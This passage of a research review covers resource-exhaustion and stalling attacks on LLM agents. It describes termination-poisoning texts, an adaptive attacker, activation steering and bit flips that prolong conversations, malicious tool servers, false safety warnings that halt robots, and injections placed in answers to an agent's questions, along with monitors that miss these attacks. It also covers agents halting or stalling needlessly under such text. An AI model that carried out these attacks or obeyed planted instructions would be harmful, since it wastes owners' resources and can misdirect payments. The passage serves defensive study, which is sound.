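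The type of task also mattered. Text that posed as a system directive lengthened technology tasks 3.58-fold but mathematics tasks only 1.68-fold. Xu and colleagues conclude that tasks with a checkable answer resist better because the agent can verify that it has finished. The evidence is only suggestive, since each subject had just eight to ten tasks and the pattern has exceptions. For example, praise had its smallest effect on science questions, although the paper lists scientific research among the vulnerable, open-ended tasks. If the pattern holds, an invoice assistant would be harder to stall while it adds up the total than while it works out what its owner wants.

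### An attacker who adapts to the target

Xu and colleagues then built LoopTrap, a program that writes a planted text for a particular model and task. It first gives the model four trivial questions, each with and without a planted instruction. GPT-4o needed two steps to name the largest ocean, but eight when instructed to verify its answer, then the method of verification, and so on. LoopTrap divides the ratio of the two step counts (4) by 5 and caps the result at 1, which gives a vulnerability score of 0.8 for that kind of instruction.

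The program uses these scores to choose a strategy. It drafts three texts that fit the task, picks the most promising and runs the agent on it. If the run does not at least double in length, the program reads the record of the agent's actions, diagnoses the failure and tries again. It can make up to three attempts in each of 20 episodes, and it saves successful texts as templates for other tasks.

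The table compares this adaptive attack with the fixed texts. The middle column shows the highest of each model's ten strategy averages from the first experiment.

| Model | Average of ten fixed strategies | Best fixed strategy | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 4.13 | 3.87 |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 4.37 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 2.45 | 4.22 |
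| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.74 | 2.49 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.74 | 2.34 | 4.31 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.73 | 2.80 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.61 |
| All models | 2.33 | 3.14 | 3.57 |

The adaptive attack raised the average from 2.33 to 3.57, and the number of tokens rose 3.93-fold. The paper also reports a peak of 25 but doesn't give the model or task. In the theory's worked example, the invoice assistant makes 4.85 checks at a cost of 10 each. Making 3.57 times as many checks would add about 125 to the owner's costs, far less than the 1,000 lost through a wrong payment. Making 25 times as many would add about 1,160, so the extra checks would cost the owner more than a wrong payment only if the increase were near the peak.

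Comparing 3.57 with 2.33 exaggerates what adaptation contributes, because the lower figure includes strategies that suit the model badly. When Xu and colleagues gave an attacker the best fixed strategy for each model and the same number of episodes, the average was 2.61. In the first experiment, however, those same strategies averaged 3.14 and scored higher than the adaptive attack on four of the eight models. The two experiments differ most for GPT-4o, where the best fixed strategy scored 4.57 in one and 2.97 in the other. Choosing the highest of ten averages inflates the result a little, but probably not enough to explain that difference. The benefit of tailoring the text therefore remains uncertain.

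Resistance to fixed texts does not guarantee resistance to tailored ones. Gemini-3-Pro was among the three most resistant models in the first experiment and the most affected in the second. A developer who tested it only with the ten standard texts would have overestimated its resistance.

The adaptive attack at least doubled the run length in 86.3% of model and task combinations. A combination counted as a success if any of up to 60 attempts worked. An outsider who plants one letter in a company's folder gets one attempt and no record of how the assistant responded. To get the same results, the outsider would need a copy of the agent to practise on and a good guess at the task. Run lengths also vary by chance, and the comparison had no condition with harmless text, so the experiment does not show how often a run would have doubled over as many attempts without hostile text.

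The quick profile can also be wrong. It rated GPT-4o as most vulnerable to nested verification, but in the main experiment, nested verification and circular dependencies were the two least effective strategies against that model. Profiling still seems to help on average, because amplification fell from 3.57 to 2.95 when the researchers removed it.

### What simulated tools leave open

When an agent in these experiments searched or opened a page, a simulator generated a plausible result for the task instead of fetching a real one. Xu and colleagues chose this design because dead links, moved pages and request limits would have added steps unrelated to the attack. They measured how long the agent worked but did not score whether its answer was right.

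One of their examples suggests how much the simulator can affect the number of steps an agent takes. GPT-4o normally took six steps to find which two countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations lie furthest apart. A fixed planted text raised this to seven, and a tailored one that divided the task into stages raised it to 24. The tailored text led the agent to look for a table of distances, and the search dragged on because none of the simulated websites it tried had one. The agent finally calculated the distances from coordinates. On the real web, it might have found the table at once or searched even longer.

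The agent gave the same answer to that question under both attacks, but its answers differed on another question, about a catastrophe described in a news article. With the fixed text, the simulated search led the agent to the Tunguska explosion and the answer "Bravo". With the tailored text, it led to a propane explosion in Toronto and the answer "Hercules". At least one answer must be wrong, and the error could come from either the planted text or the simulator. The study therefore can't establish whether termination poisoning only delays an agent or also makes it less accurate.

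The simulator also ensured that the agent read the planted text, whereas a real attacker has to get the agent to open the right page or file. Repeating a step with a simulated tool has no real consequences, but an invoice assistant using real tools may send the supplier the same email again.

### Models that answer with another question

Termination poisoning makes an agent do more work by itself. Coalson and colleagues studied turn amplification, in which the model instead asks the user questions. They tested it on requests that needed little or no clarification. Half were general requests, such as one for three examples of an environmental issue, and half were school mathematics problems. A second language model played the user and answered the first model's questions. After each reply, it also judged whether the original request had been completely answered. The conversation ended when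 it had, or after ten replies.

The four open-weight models in the study had 3 billion to 22 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that power leading agents. Without an attack, they needed 1.0 to 1.1 replies on average.

The attack changes the model's *activations*, the numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes a text. Coalson and colleagues first generated 5,000 conversations in which an assistant put off answering for ten turns. They then searched for a list of numbers, called a vector, for each layer that would make such evasive replies more likely. If *h* stands for a layer's activations at the last token of the user's message and *v* for that layer's vector, the attack replaces

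*h* with *h* + *v*

before the model writes its reply. The same vectors worked for every request and multiplied the number of replies by 8.6 on average. Because the model rereads the whole conversation each time, the tokens it had to process rose 88-fold. At typical prices, a conversation would cost about 9.6 times as much.

Two further tests examined where this behaviour arises in the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the first layer produced 86% to 95% of the full effect. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, activations resembled the vectors more closely in prolonged conversations than in ordinary ones, even without the vectors added. The vectors therefore seem to correspond to something the model already computes when a conversation is prolonged. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and that some vectors may have other roles, such as keeping the replies fluent.

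They call the vectors universal because one set works across different requests. But they fitted a separate set for each model, so the results do not show that an attacker could use one model's vectors on another.

### How much access the attacker needs

Coalson and colleagues compared several ways to produce the same behaviour. The table gives the average number of replies that Llama3-8B needed, up to a maximum of ten. The last two columns show the results for the general requests with each of the two defences they tried.

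| What the attacker does | What the attacker must control | General requests | Mathematics | With a defensive system message | With sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Starts every reply with a request to clarify | The model's output | 3.3 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Writes the system message | The developer's instructions | 8.5 | 5.3 | Not tested | 1.8 |
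| Adds vectors to the activations | The running model | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Retrains the model | The weights, once | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Flips 25 bits in memory | The hardware that runs the model | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The retraining adds a small set of weights, which the attacker can merge into the model before publishing it for others to download. In the smallest version, the attacker trained a set of parameters only 0.03% the size of the model, and Llama3-8B still needed 7.9 replies to general requests. The bit flips rely on Rowhammer, in which an attacker who shares hardware with the victim accesses memory so intensively that neighbouring bits change. The bit-flip attack was much weaker, but it altered only 25 of the model's 8 billion weights.

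An attacker who can write the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may not need to change the weights. On general requests, a system message telling Llama3-8B to reply only with clarifying questions worked as well as the vectors. On Mistral-22B it worked better, with 9.4 replies compared with 8.1. None of the experiments put the attack in a document, such as a letter in a shared folder, which a model has much less reason to obey than the system message it is supposed to follow.

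In a second version of the test, the simulated user ended every message by demanding a complete answer. Under the hostile system message, this cut the number of replies to general requests from 8.5 to 4.4 for Llama3-8B, and it also helped with two of the other three models. With the vectors, all four models took slightly more replies than before. Demanding an answer may therefore break a loop caused by an instruction, but it is unlikely to break one caused by altering the model internally.

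The defensive system message told the model to answer at once and to ask only when a request was genuinely ambiguous. It reduced the effect of the bit flips but had no effect on the retrained model or the one with added vectors. When the attacker wrote the start of each reply, the model needed nearly twice as many replies with the defence as without it. Showing the model five direct answers to other requests worked better, particularly against the hostile system message, but it multiplied the input tokens for ordinary requests by 58.

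The published conversations suggest that the model's questions have little to do with uncertainty. In one, the user asks for three examples of an environmental issue and says that any region will do, but the model goes on to ask about types of pollution, time periods, industries and regulations, basing each new question on the previous answer. In the theory of stopping, an honest answer usually brings the assistant closer to a decision, whereas a model altered in this way only uses it to ask another question. A simulated user tolerates this for ten turns, but a real one would probably give up sooner. Coalson and colleagues therefore present their counts as a measure of the model's tendency to prolong a conversation, not as a prediction of how long people would continue.

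### A tool that withholds its result

An outsider can also interfere with the agent's loop by supplying one of its tools. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The attacker runs the tool's server and can change the descriptions and messages that the agent reads, but cannot alter the model, the user's request or the rest of the agent's software.

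The invoice assistant might use a service that looks up who owns a bank account. A malicious version of this service would present the lookup as a series of stages. With each call, the assistant has to state the current stage and write out a long list of irrelevant numbers. If the list is complete, the service reports progress and requests the next stage. If the assistant has shortened the list, it has to repeat the stage. After the last stage, the service returns the account holder's name, and the assistant completes its task correctly.

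Zhou and colleagues used a search program to refine the wording of the messages and tested six models on two sets of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. The table gives four of the twelve results. The last column counts only runs where the attack worked and the final answer was right, so the true share of right answers may be higher.

| Model and task set | Tokens per task, normal | Tokens per task, attacked | Increase | Tasks solved, normal | Attack worked and task solved |
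|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315-fold | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102-fold | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66-fold | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658-fold | 83.8% | 78.2% |

The largest and smallest increases in these rows are also the largest and smallest in the whole experiment. Energy use rose 100-fold to 560-fold, and other work on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed. The search program helped but was not essential. On Qwen-3-32B, a hand-written version without it still raised the output to 37,425 tokens, although only 51.3% of runs were both long and correct.

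Counting steps would greatly understate this attack. The budget was six tool calls per task, so Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 13,600 tokens per call. If the task normally takes one call, the number of steps grows only about sixfold, and the remaining fifty-fold increase in tokens comes from longer calls. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, steps and tokens grew by similar factors.

The agent is not obviously wrong to continue. It has no other source for the result, each call advances the process, and the result does arrive. As in the theory, the resources used by earlier calls can't be recovered, so at each stage the agent only has to decide whether one more call is worthwhile. Checking where the messages came from would not help, because they really do come from the tool. The agent would have to notice that an account look-up should not use this many resources.

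Some common monitors were poor at detecting these attacks. Zhou and colleagues tried a filter that flags text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, but the hostile messages were no harder to predict than ordinary tool descriptions. They also asked the model itself whether it should abort, and gave the full record to two safety classifiers, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. All three flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

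The safety classifiers missed the attack because they look for dangerous content, and a list of numbers is harmless. An operator could still spot the attack in a simple log, because a task that normally takes 260 tokens would have taken 80,000. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern. In their tests, limits on tokens or calls capped how much the agent used, but the attack generally used whatever the limit allowed.

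These experiments also took place in an emulator, with prepared tool results and only one tool per task. An agent with another way to look up the account might abandon the slow service. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) comes closer to that situation by registering a malicious server alongside normal tools. The agent's calls each seem plausible but combine into cycles, and the agent also does its task less well. The earlier *Breaking Agents* (2024) was inspired by denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website until users cannot reach it. Zhou and colleagues describe the loops it caused as repetitive or off-task and say they often made the task fail. An attack that leaves the answer correct gives the user less reason to complain, so it may continue for longer.

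Other attacks lengthen the model's reasoning within a single reply. Overthink plants a decoy problem in material the model retrieves, so that the model works on the decoy while still answering the user's question. ThinkTrap aims to cause seemingly endless reasoning, and Coalson and colleagues group it with other attacks that use crafted prompts to make replies longer or more computationally demanding. When Zhou and colleagues tested Overthink with the decoy in the user's request, it raised Qwen-3-32B's output on ToolBench from 638 to 8,743 tokens, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 260 to 389. Such attacks waste computing and delay the answer, but they don't necessarily make the agent less certain about what its principal wants. For example, an invoice assistant could spend thousands of tokens on a decoy puzzle and then pay the right account without asking anyone.

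### Doubts about what the principal wants

None of these experiments reproduces the stalled invoice payment, in which planted documents keep sending the assistant back to its owner. Xu and colleagues plant text from outside, but the text casts doubt on whether the work is thorough, and their agents have no user to consult. Coalson and colleagues simulate a user who faces endless questions, but their attacker controls the model, its output or its instructions. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the tool withholds a result but doesn't make the request ambiguous. Steinberg and Gal study false safety alerts that halt a robot.

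A brief search found no experiment in which a third party plants ambiguity about the principal's intent and researchers count how often the agent questions its real user. The nearest result was *ASPI* (2026), which tests whether asking for clarification makes agents more vulnerable to prompt injection. *ASPI* removes a detail from the task so that the agent has to ask, then hides the attacker's goal in the reply. This attack depends on the content of the reply and needs only one question.

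Existing results do not show whether planted ambiguity would work. It might, because agents prolong their work in response to text that gives them no good reason to, and at least some models will keep asking questions when instructed to. However, a direct answer from the owner should count for much more than an anonymous letter, so an agent that weighs its sources sensibly might ask once and then pay. The attacker would have to keep supplying conflicts that the owner's earlier answers do not settle, and no experiment has measured how difficult that is.

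The usual measure, the step amplification factor, could also miss the attack, because in many toolkits a question to the user ends the run. Suppose the assistant normally pays an invoice in six steps, but under attack it makes two look-ups and then asks the owner a question, for a total of three steps. The factor is 0.5, which would normally mean the assistant had become faster. When the owner replies, a new run begins, and another planted document leads to another question after three more steps. After eight rounds, the owner has answered eight questions and the invoice is still unpaid, but the factor for every run is 0.5. To detect this, an experimenter would have to follow the task across runs and count the questions the owner answers before the invoice is paid.

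## Experiments on halting and asking as fallbacks

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can halt or ask. Designers often treat both as safe because neither commits the principal to anything. Two studies from 2026 measured the harm each can cause when an attacker exploits it. Steinberg and Gal used false warnings to halt simulated household robots. *ASPI* tested what agents do when they ask a question and an attacker's instruction arrives with the answer.

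### False warnings to a household robot

At each decision point in Steinberg and Gal's simulation, a model controlling a robot received a picture of a room, a transcript of audio from the robot's microphone, the conversation so far and a task, such as fetching a bottle. It chose one of 25 actions, including moving, picking something up, stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The attacker had 15 short phrases to add to the transcript. Eight told the robot to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven reported a hazard such as smoke.

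The four models, which read both images and text, were Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each ran under seven system prompts, one that trusted the audio and six that defended against it. The researchers also routed speech in three ways:

- the operator's voice and background speech shared one transcript;
- the transcript labelled the operator as verified and other speakers as unknown;
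- the operator typed instructions, and only background speech went through the microphone.

Averaged over all models, prompts and routes, the weakest phrase brought the robot to a full stop in 1.7% of trials and the strongest in 33.9%. Orders to stop generally worked better than reports of hazards. Among the hazard reports, the one about an overheating motor stopped the robot most often (10.9%). Steinberg and Gal say this is because the robot couldn't use its camera to disprove the report. A report of a spill on the floor, which the robot could check with its camera, stopped it in only 2.4% of trials. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gas leak is also invisible, and a report of one stopped the robot in only 3.8%.

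Labelling the speaker as unknown reduced full stops for InternVL from 11.8% to 4.9%, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5-Nano, and Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly more often. Full stops were rarest, at 2.2% to 3.9%, when the operator typed. The reason is unclear because the paper's account of the design puts the false warning in the audio transcript, while its discussion puts it in the operator's text.

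### Different warnings and repeated ones

Steinberg and Gal also gave the robot two or three warnings together, either repeating one phrase or using different ones. The table shows how often the robot came to a full stop when they used the six strongest phrases. Without an attack, undefended models came to a full stop in fewer than 0.5% of trials.

| Warnings | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
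|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| Two, the same | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Two, different | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| Three, the same | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three, different | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Adding a different warning raised Qwen's rate from 70.0% to 90.0%, while repeating the first one lowered it to 45.8%. Different warnings also worked much better than repeated ones against GPT-5-Nano and InternVL. For Gemini, the gap was only 2.5 points with two warnings but grew to 18.3 with three. The paper says in one place that different phrases are two to four times as effective as repeated ones, and in another that they are two to eight times as effective. The largest ratio in these results is 2.7, for InternVL with three warnings.

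Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as corroborating each other. An order to stop followed by a report of an overheating motor seems like two signs of the same emergency, while a single shout might be noise. The models' written reasoning fits this account. When a robot stopped after two different warnings, it cited more than one kind of signal in its reasoning 63.0% of the time, compared with 46.1% after a repeated warning.

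Combining an order to stop with a hazard report stopped the robot in 31.3% of trials, while combining two orders stopped it in 28.0%. This doesn't fit the simpler explanation that a second phrase gives the attacker another chance to hit on one that works. If that were the reason, two orders should work better, because an order alone works better than a hazard report alone.

That difference is small, but the rates for single phrases strengthen the case. Hazard reports alone stopped the robot in 5.2% of trials and orders alone in 19.5%. If the two phrases worked separately, a mixed pair could succeed in at most 24.7% of trials, the sum of the two rates. The observed rate was 31.3%, which suggests that the phrases reinforce each other, assuming the orders in the mixed pairs were of average strength. Steinberg and Gal present corroboration as a hypothesis that would need a study of the models'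 internal workings to confirm.

### What several reports from one source are worth

Warnings from one attacker's loudspeaker are all false together, like documents copied from one forged letter. After the first warning, a second gives the robot almost no new information, however different it sounds.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, restate a standard formula for this. If *k* reports have normally distributed errors of equal size, and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the reports are worth

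*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Three reports are worth three when *ρ* is 0, 1.5 when it is 0.5, and one when it is 1. For reports that are simply right or wrong, Shao and colleagues calculated the value of three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable. They were worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at 1. Even a modest link between the reports therefore removes most of the value of the second and third.

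Language models seem to detect dependence between sources mainly when the wording is identical. Most of the models tested in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) heavily discounted exact repetitions. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged claims from news reports that all copied one original. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 69% of claims when the copies were identical and a note falsely called them independent, but 100% when the copies used different wording. An attacker can therefore easily mislead a model that relies on wording to judge independence by rewording the same message.

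Telling a model to count each source once is only a partial solution. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models, using puzzles for which they could calculate the correct probability. When the reports from a source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, so they discarded useful evidence and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent, but more accurate when they were copies.

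Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted too strongly to a similar hint in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. When told in a note that all the reports came from one source, it rejected every claim. Without a note, it accepted 64% of claims supported by a single report. A robot that reacted this way would ignore two warnings if told they shared a source, even if the first was true.

### Prompts that tell the robot to be sceptical

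Steinberg and Gal counted complete stops and also calculated the *disruption success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot halts, raises a false alert or acknowledges the warning instead of advancing its task. Some robots do these things even when nobody attacks them, so the rate has to be compared with a baseline. The table shows Qwen's results for the five strongest phrases, and its last column gives the increase in disruption over trials without an attack.

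| What the system prompt says about audio | Full stops | All disruption | Increase over no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust it | 84% | 96% | 61.1 points |
| Obey only the registered operator's voice | 94% | 100% | 49.2 points |
| Never stop on audio alone, but slow down and alert the operator | 45% | 100% | 55.4 points |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 28% | 100% | 69.3 points |
| Compare the warning with the camera picture | 28% | 86% | 36.9 points |
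| Wait for three consistent warnings in five seconds | 6% | 87% | 52.9 points |
| Ignore all warnings | 10% | 98% | 32.3 points |

The increases come from a separate comparison and may cover a different mix of phrases. The paper also reports an increase of 31.5 points for the prompt that told Qwen to ignore all warnings.

Under that prompt, Qwen's full stops fell from 84% to 10%, but 98% of trials still ended in some form of disruption. In 88% of trials, the robot acknowledged the warning, typically adding that it would not act on it. The attack increased disruption by 31.5 points, which implies that even without an attack, an operator using this prompt would lose 66.5% of the robot's decisions to pointless replies.

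The baseline is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports that Qwen's disruption never exceeded 59.8% in trials without an attack, and that Qwen acknowledged messages in only 5% to 25% of those trials. If the true baseline were 25%, the attack would account for 73 points instead of 31.5.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that defensive prompts change the form of the disruption without preventing it. This fits Qwen's results, but the best prompts prevented most of the disruption in Gemini and GPT-5-Nano. Telling Gemini to ignore warnings cut its total disruption from 77% to 5%, which is within its range of 4% to 18% without an attack. Total disruption for GPT-5-Nano fell from 70.4% to 5.4% when it had to wait for three consistent warnings. For InternVL, it never fell below 32%, compared with a baseline of about 3%.

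The three-warning rule looks strong partly because the attacker in this test gave only one warning, and an attacker with a loudspeaker could give three. The voting rule for five sources counts separate channels, so one attacker cannot gain more votes just by repeating a warning.

The prompt that told the robot to ignore warnings also made it ignore real ones. All four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. GPT-5-Nano resisted the attack best under this prompt, with full stops in 1.7% of trials, but it responded to only 0.6% of genuine hazards. In signal detection terms, the prompt shifted the robot's criterion but did not make it better at telling false warnings from true ones.

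### What the disruption rate counts

These rates describe single decisions, so 98% disruption does not mean that 98% of tasks failed. A robot that acknowledges one false warning loses one turn and can fetch the bottle on the next. To stall it completely, an attacker would have to keep sending warnings, and the robot would lose more turns the more often they arrived. The rates also include some obedient behaviour. One prompt tells the robot to alert its operator, and that alert is counted as a success for the attacker.

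The researchers also tested four-turn conversations in which the model could see its earlier replies. Under the trusting prompt, Qwen came to a full stop on 87.0% of the attacked turns and InternVL on 78.2%. Steinberg and Gal compare these figures with single-turn rates of 28.2% and 17.6% and conclude that earlier talk of danger primes a model to stop. The choice of phrases may explain much of the difference for Qwen, because a single strong phrase already stopped it in 84% of isolated decisions. InternVL's rate with the strong phrases was 45%, so the longer conversation may have affected that model more.

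In Qwen at least, halting seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of the model from which someone had removed the effects of safety training. It came to a full stop in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. Removing the safety training also made the robot much less useful. Even without an attack, it failed to advance its task in 65% to 95% of trials, depending on the prompt.

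All six defences were prompts. A prompt cannot verify a voice because the model receives only a transcript, which probably explains why the registered-voice rule was the weakest defence on average. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker before the words reach the model, or using separate hardware for emergency stops, but they tested neither. Their results show that a language model struggles to tell true warnings from false ones by reading them, but leave open whether a robot must choose between safety and availability.

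### An attack in the answer to a question

Asking seems to avoid this problem, because the agent can get the information it lacks and then finish the task. *ASPI* tests this in 728 scenarios from office work, messaging, travel and banking. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an action an attacker wants the agent to take. Each task also has a second version, which leaves out one detail that the agent cannot find with its tools. In one banking task, for example, the user asks the agent to update a rent payment. The second version leaves out the word "rent", so the agent has to ask which payment the user means.

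Each scenario ran under eight conditions. Four used the complete request. One of these had no attack, and the other three placed the attacker's instruction in a tool result, the user's request or a follow-up message. The remaining four used the incomplete request. After the agent asked its question, it received an honest answer in one condition and an attack in the other three, through a tool result, the answer returned by the question tool or a message from the user. In the last two of these, the reply also supplied the missing detail, so the agent needed part of the message that carried the attack.

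The table compares an attack in an ordinary tool result with one in the answer to the agent's question, for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Success in a tool result, complete request | Success in the answer to a question | Change | Due to the agent's state | Due to the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | +4.9 | +0.2 | +4.7 |
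| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 12.0% | +12.0 | 0.0 | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | +22.9 | +2.3 | +20.6 |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | +31.3 | −1.2 | +32.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | +33.3 | +5.0 | +28.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | +46.3 | −4.6 | +50.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | +10.2 | −16.1 | +26.3 |

The first column of results covers all 728 scenarios, and the second covers only those in which the model asked. The changes, in percentage points, compare the same scenarios in both conditions, so they can differ slightly from the gap between the first two columns.

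Several models that almost never obeyed an instruction in a tool result obeyed one about a third of the time when it came with an answer they had requested. Claude Opus 4.7 was barely affected, so the weakness is not inevitable. In the banking scenarios, which are closest to the invoice case, the attack's success rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 88.2% for Qwen3-235B.

The models asked in 54% to 81% of scenarios. o3 asked in 55.8%, and an attack worked in 34.0% of those cases, or about 19% of all scenarios. An agent that never asked would be immune to this attack but would have to guess the missing detail.

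### The agent's state and the channel

Asking a question puts the agent in the middle of resolving a doubt, and it also lets the attacker's text arrive through a channel from which the agent expects an answer. *ASPI* separates these two effects with an intermediate condition, in which the agent has asked its question but the attack still arrives in an ordinary tool result. Comparing this condition with the one where the request is complete shows the effect of the agent's state. Comparing it with the one where the attack is in the answer shows the additional effect of the channel.

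For Gemini 3 Flash, the state added 5.0 points to attack success and the channel added 28.3. For DeepSeek V3.2, the state reduced attack success by 16.1 points, so having asked a question made this model less likely to obey an attack in a tool result. The state had no consistent effect across the models, while the channel increased attack success for every model except Claude Opus 4.7. The agent's trust in a reply it has requested therefore seems to matter more than its uncertainty.

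The channel effect probably includes a difference in wording. The paper describes the attack as the same across conditions, but another language model wrote each hostile answer to fit the agent's question and work in the attacker's goal. An instruction in a search result cannot fit the conversation so closely. Some of the 28.3 points may therefore come from better wording, and the experiment cannot show how many.

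Asking better questions would not eliminate this weakness, because attacks often succeeded even when the agent had asked for exactly the missing detail. Many agents then both completed the user's task and carried out the attacker's instruction. Siegel (2026) warns in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, a summary published by Scale AI, that a test of task completion alone would count such a run as a success.

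Attacks sent as messages from the user succeeded even more often. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed them in 85.5% of cases after asking a question, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 58.3%. It is harder to call this obedience a failure, because an agent is supposed to follow its user. If an attacker can write as the user, the agent may have no evidence that the instruction is false. The answer to a question is an intermediate case, because it usually comes from the user but may reach the agent through an intermediary.

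*ASPI* describes three ways in which an attacker could get text into the answer:

- the user consults a document that the attacker has altered and passes on part of it;
- the question goes to a shared chat channel or an email thread where someone else can reply;
- the software that carries the answer back to the agent adds material from a source that the attacker controls.

The experiment placed the hostile text directly in the answer, so it does not measure how often an attacker could manage any of these.

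### Filters and the tasks they cost

*ASPI* tested two defences on two Gemini models. One filtered suspicious passages out of incoming messages while trying to keep the rest. The other removed tools that the task did not seem to need, but always kept the tool for asking questions. The table shows how often attacks in the answer to an agent's question succeeded, and how often agents completed the task when the answer was honest.

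| Model | Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed with an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Message filter | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fewer tools | 23.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 24.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Message filter | 12.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fewer tools | 19.3% | 68.8% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, removing tools stopped more attacks than filtering messages and let the agent complete more tasks. The filter more than halved the number of tasks completed in runs without attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the filter halved the attack's success rate but lowered the task completion rate by 36 points. Siegel explains that the needed answer and the unwanted instruction often arrive in the same message, so it is hard to remove the instruction without damaging the answer. Removing tools, however, cannot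 block an attack that uses a tool the task needs.

Asking could also reduce task completion before any defence was added. Gemini 3 Flash completed 92.6% of tasks when the request was complete, but 55.2% of those where it had to ask and received an honest answer. The paper says that clarification consistently reduces task completion, but o3 and Kimi K2.5 completed a larger share of tasks after asking. Each model asked in a different set of scenarios, which may have been easier or harder than the rest, so these differences do not precisely measure the effect of asking.

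### From a planted doubt to a forged answer

These results suggest a two-stage attack. The attacker first plants a contradiction that makes the agent ask its user a question, then uses the answer to deliver an instruction. Clarification flooding would then both waste the user's time and give the attacker another chance to deliver an instruction with every extra question.

In *ASPI*, the researchers themselves deleted a detail so that the agent would ask about it, and they also supplied the hostile answer. The claim that the combined attack would work is therefore inferred from how its parts behave.

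*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that outsiders can make an agent ask its user questions. Li, Li and colleagues planted instructions that lacked details needed to carry them out, and the instructions stayed in the agent's conversation, memory or saved skills until a later task. Across seven models, agents obtained all the missing details from a simulated user in 50.9% of runs. In one run, the user wanted a coffee shop, and the agent asked for the identifier of a private code repository.

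That experiment covers only the first stage. Its planted text was an instruction, whereas the letters in the shared folder only contradict each other. The simulated user gave true answers, which the agent then used for the attacker's purpose. Multiplying this 50.9% by a success rate from *ASPI* would not estimate the chance that the combined attack works, because the models, tasks and kinds of doubt all differ.

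An attacker who planted the doubt would be better able to predict the agent's question than one who merely waited for it. The hostile answers in *ASPI* fitted the agent's question because the program that wrote them could read it. An outsider normally can't read the question, but someone who has planted two account numbers can guess that the assistant will ask which one is right and prepare a reply in advance.

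The attacker might not need access to the owner's reply. When the assistant asks which account to use, the owner may open the shared folder to check, find a letter the attacker planted there, and reply with the wrong account number. The answer would come from the real owner through an authenticated channel, and it would contain no instruction for a filter to remove. The assistant would then have good reason to stop asking and make the payment. *ASPI* did not test this case, because its hostile answers always gave the missing detail correctly before adding the attacker's request.

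## Observation: deployed agents, tired approvers and payment fraud

Most of the experiments on language-model agents used simulated tools or simulated users. In ordinary use, an agent has an owner who reads its questions, approves its commands and pays for its running time. Records from such use show how often agents ask and how carefully people answer. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because nobody reruns the task without the suspicious message to see when the agent would otherwise have stopped.

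### Agents that strangers could write to

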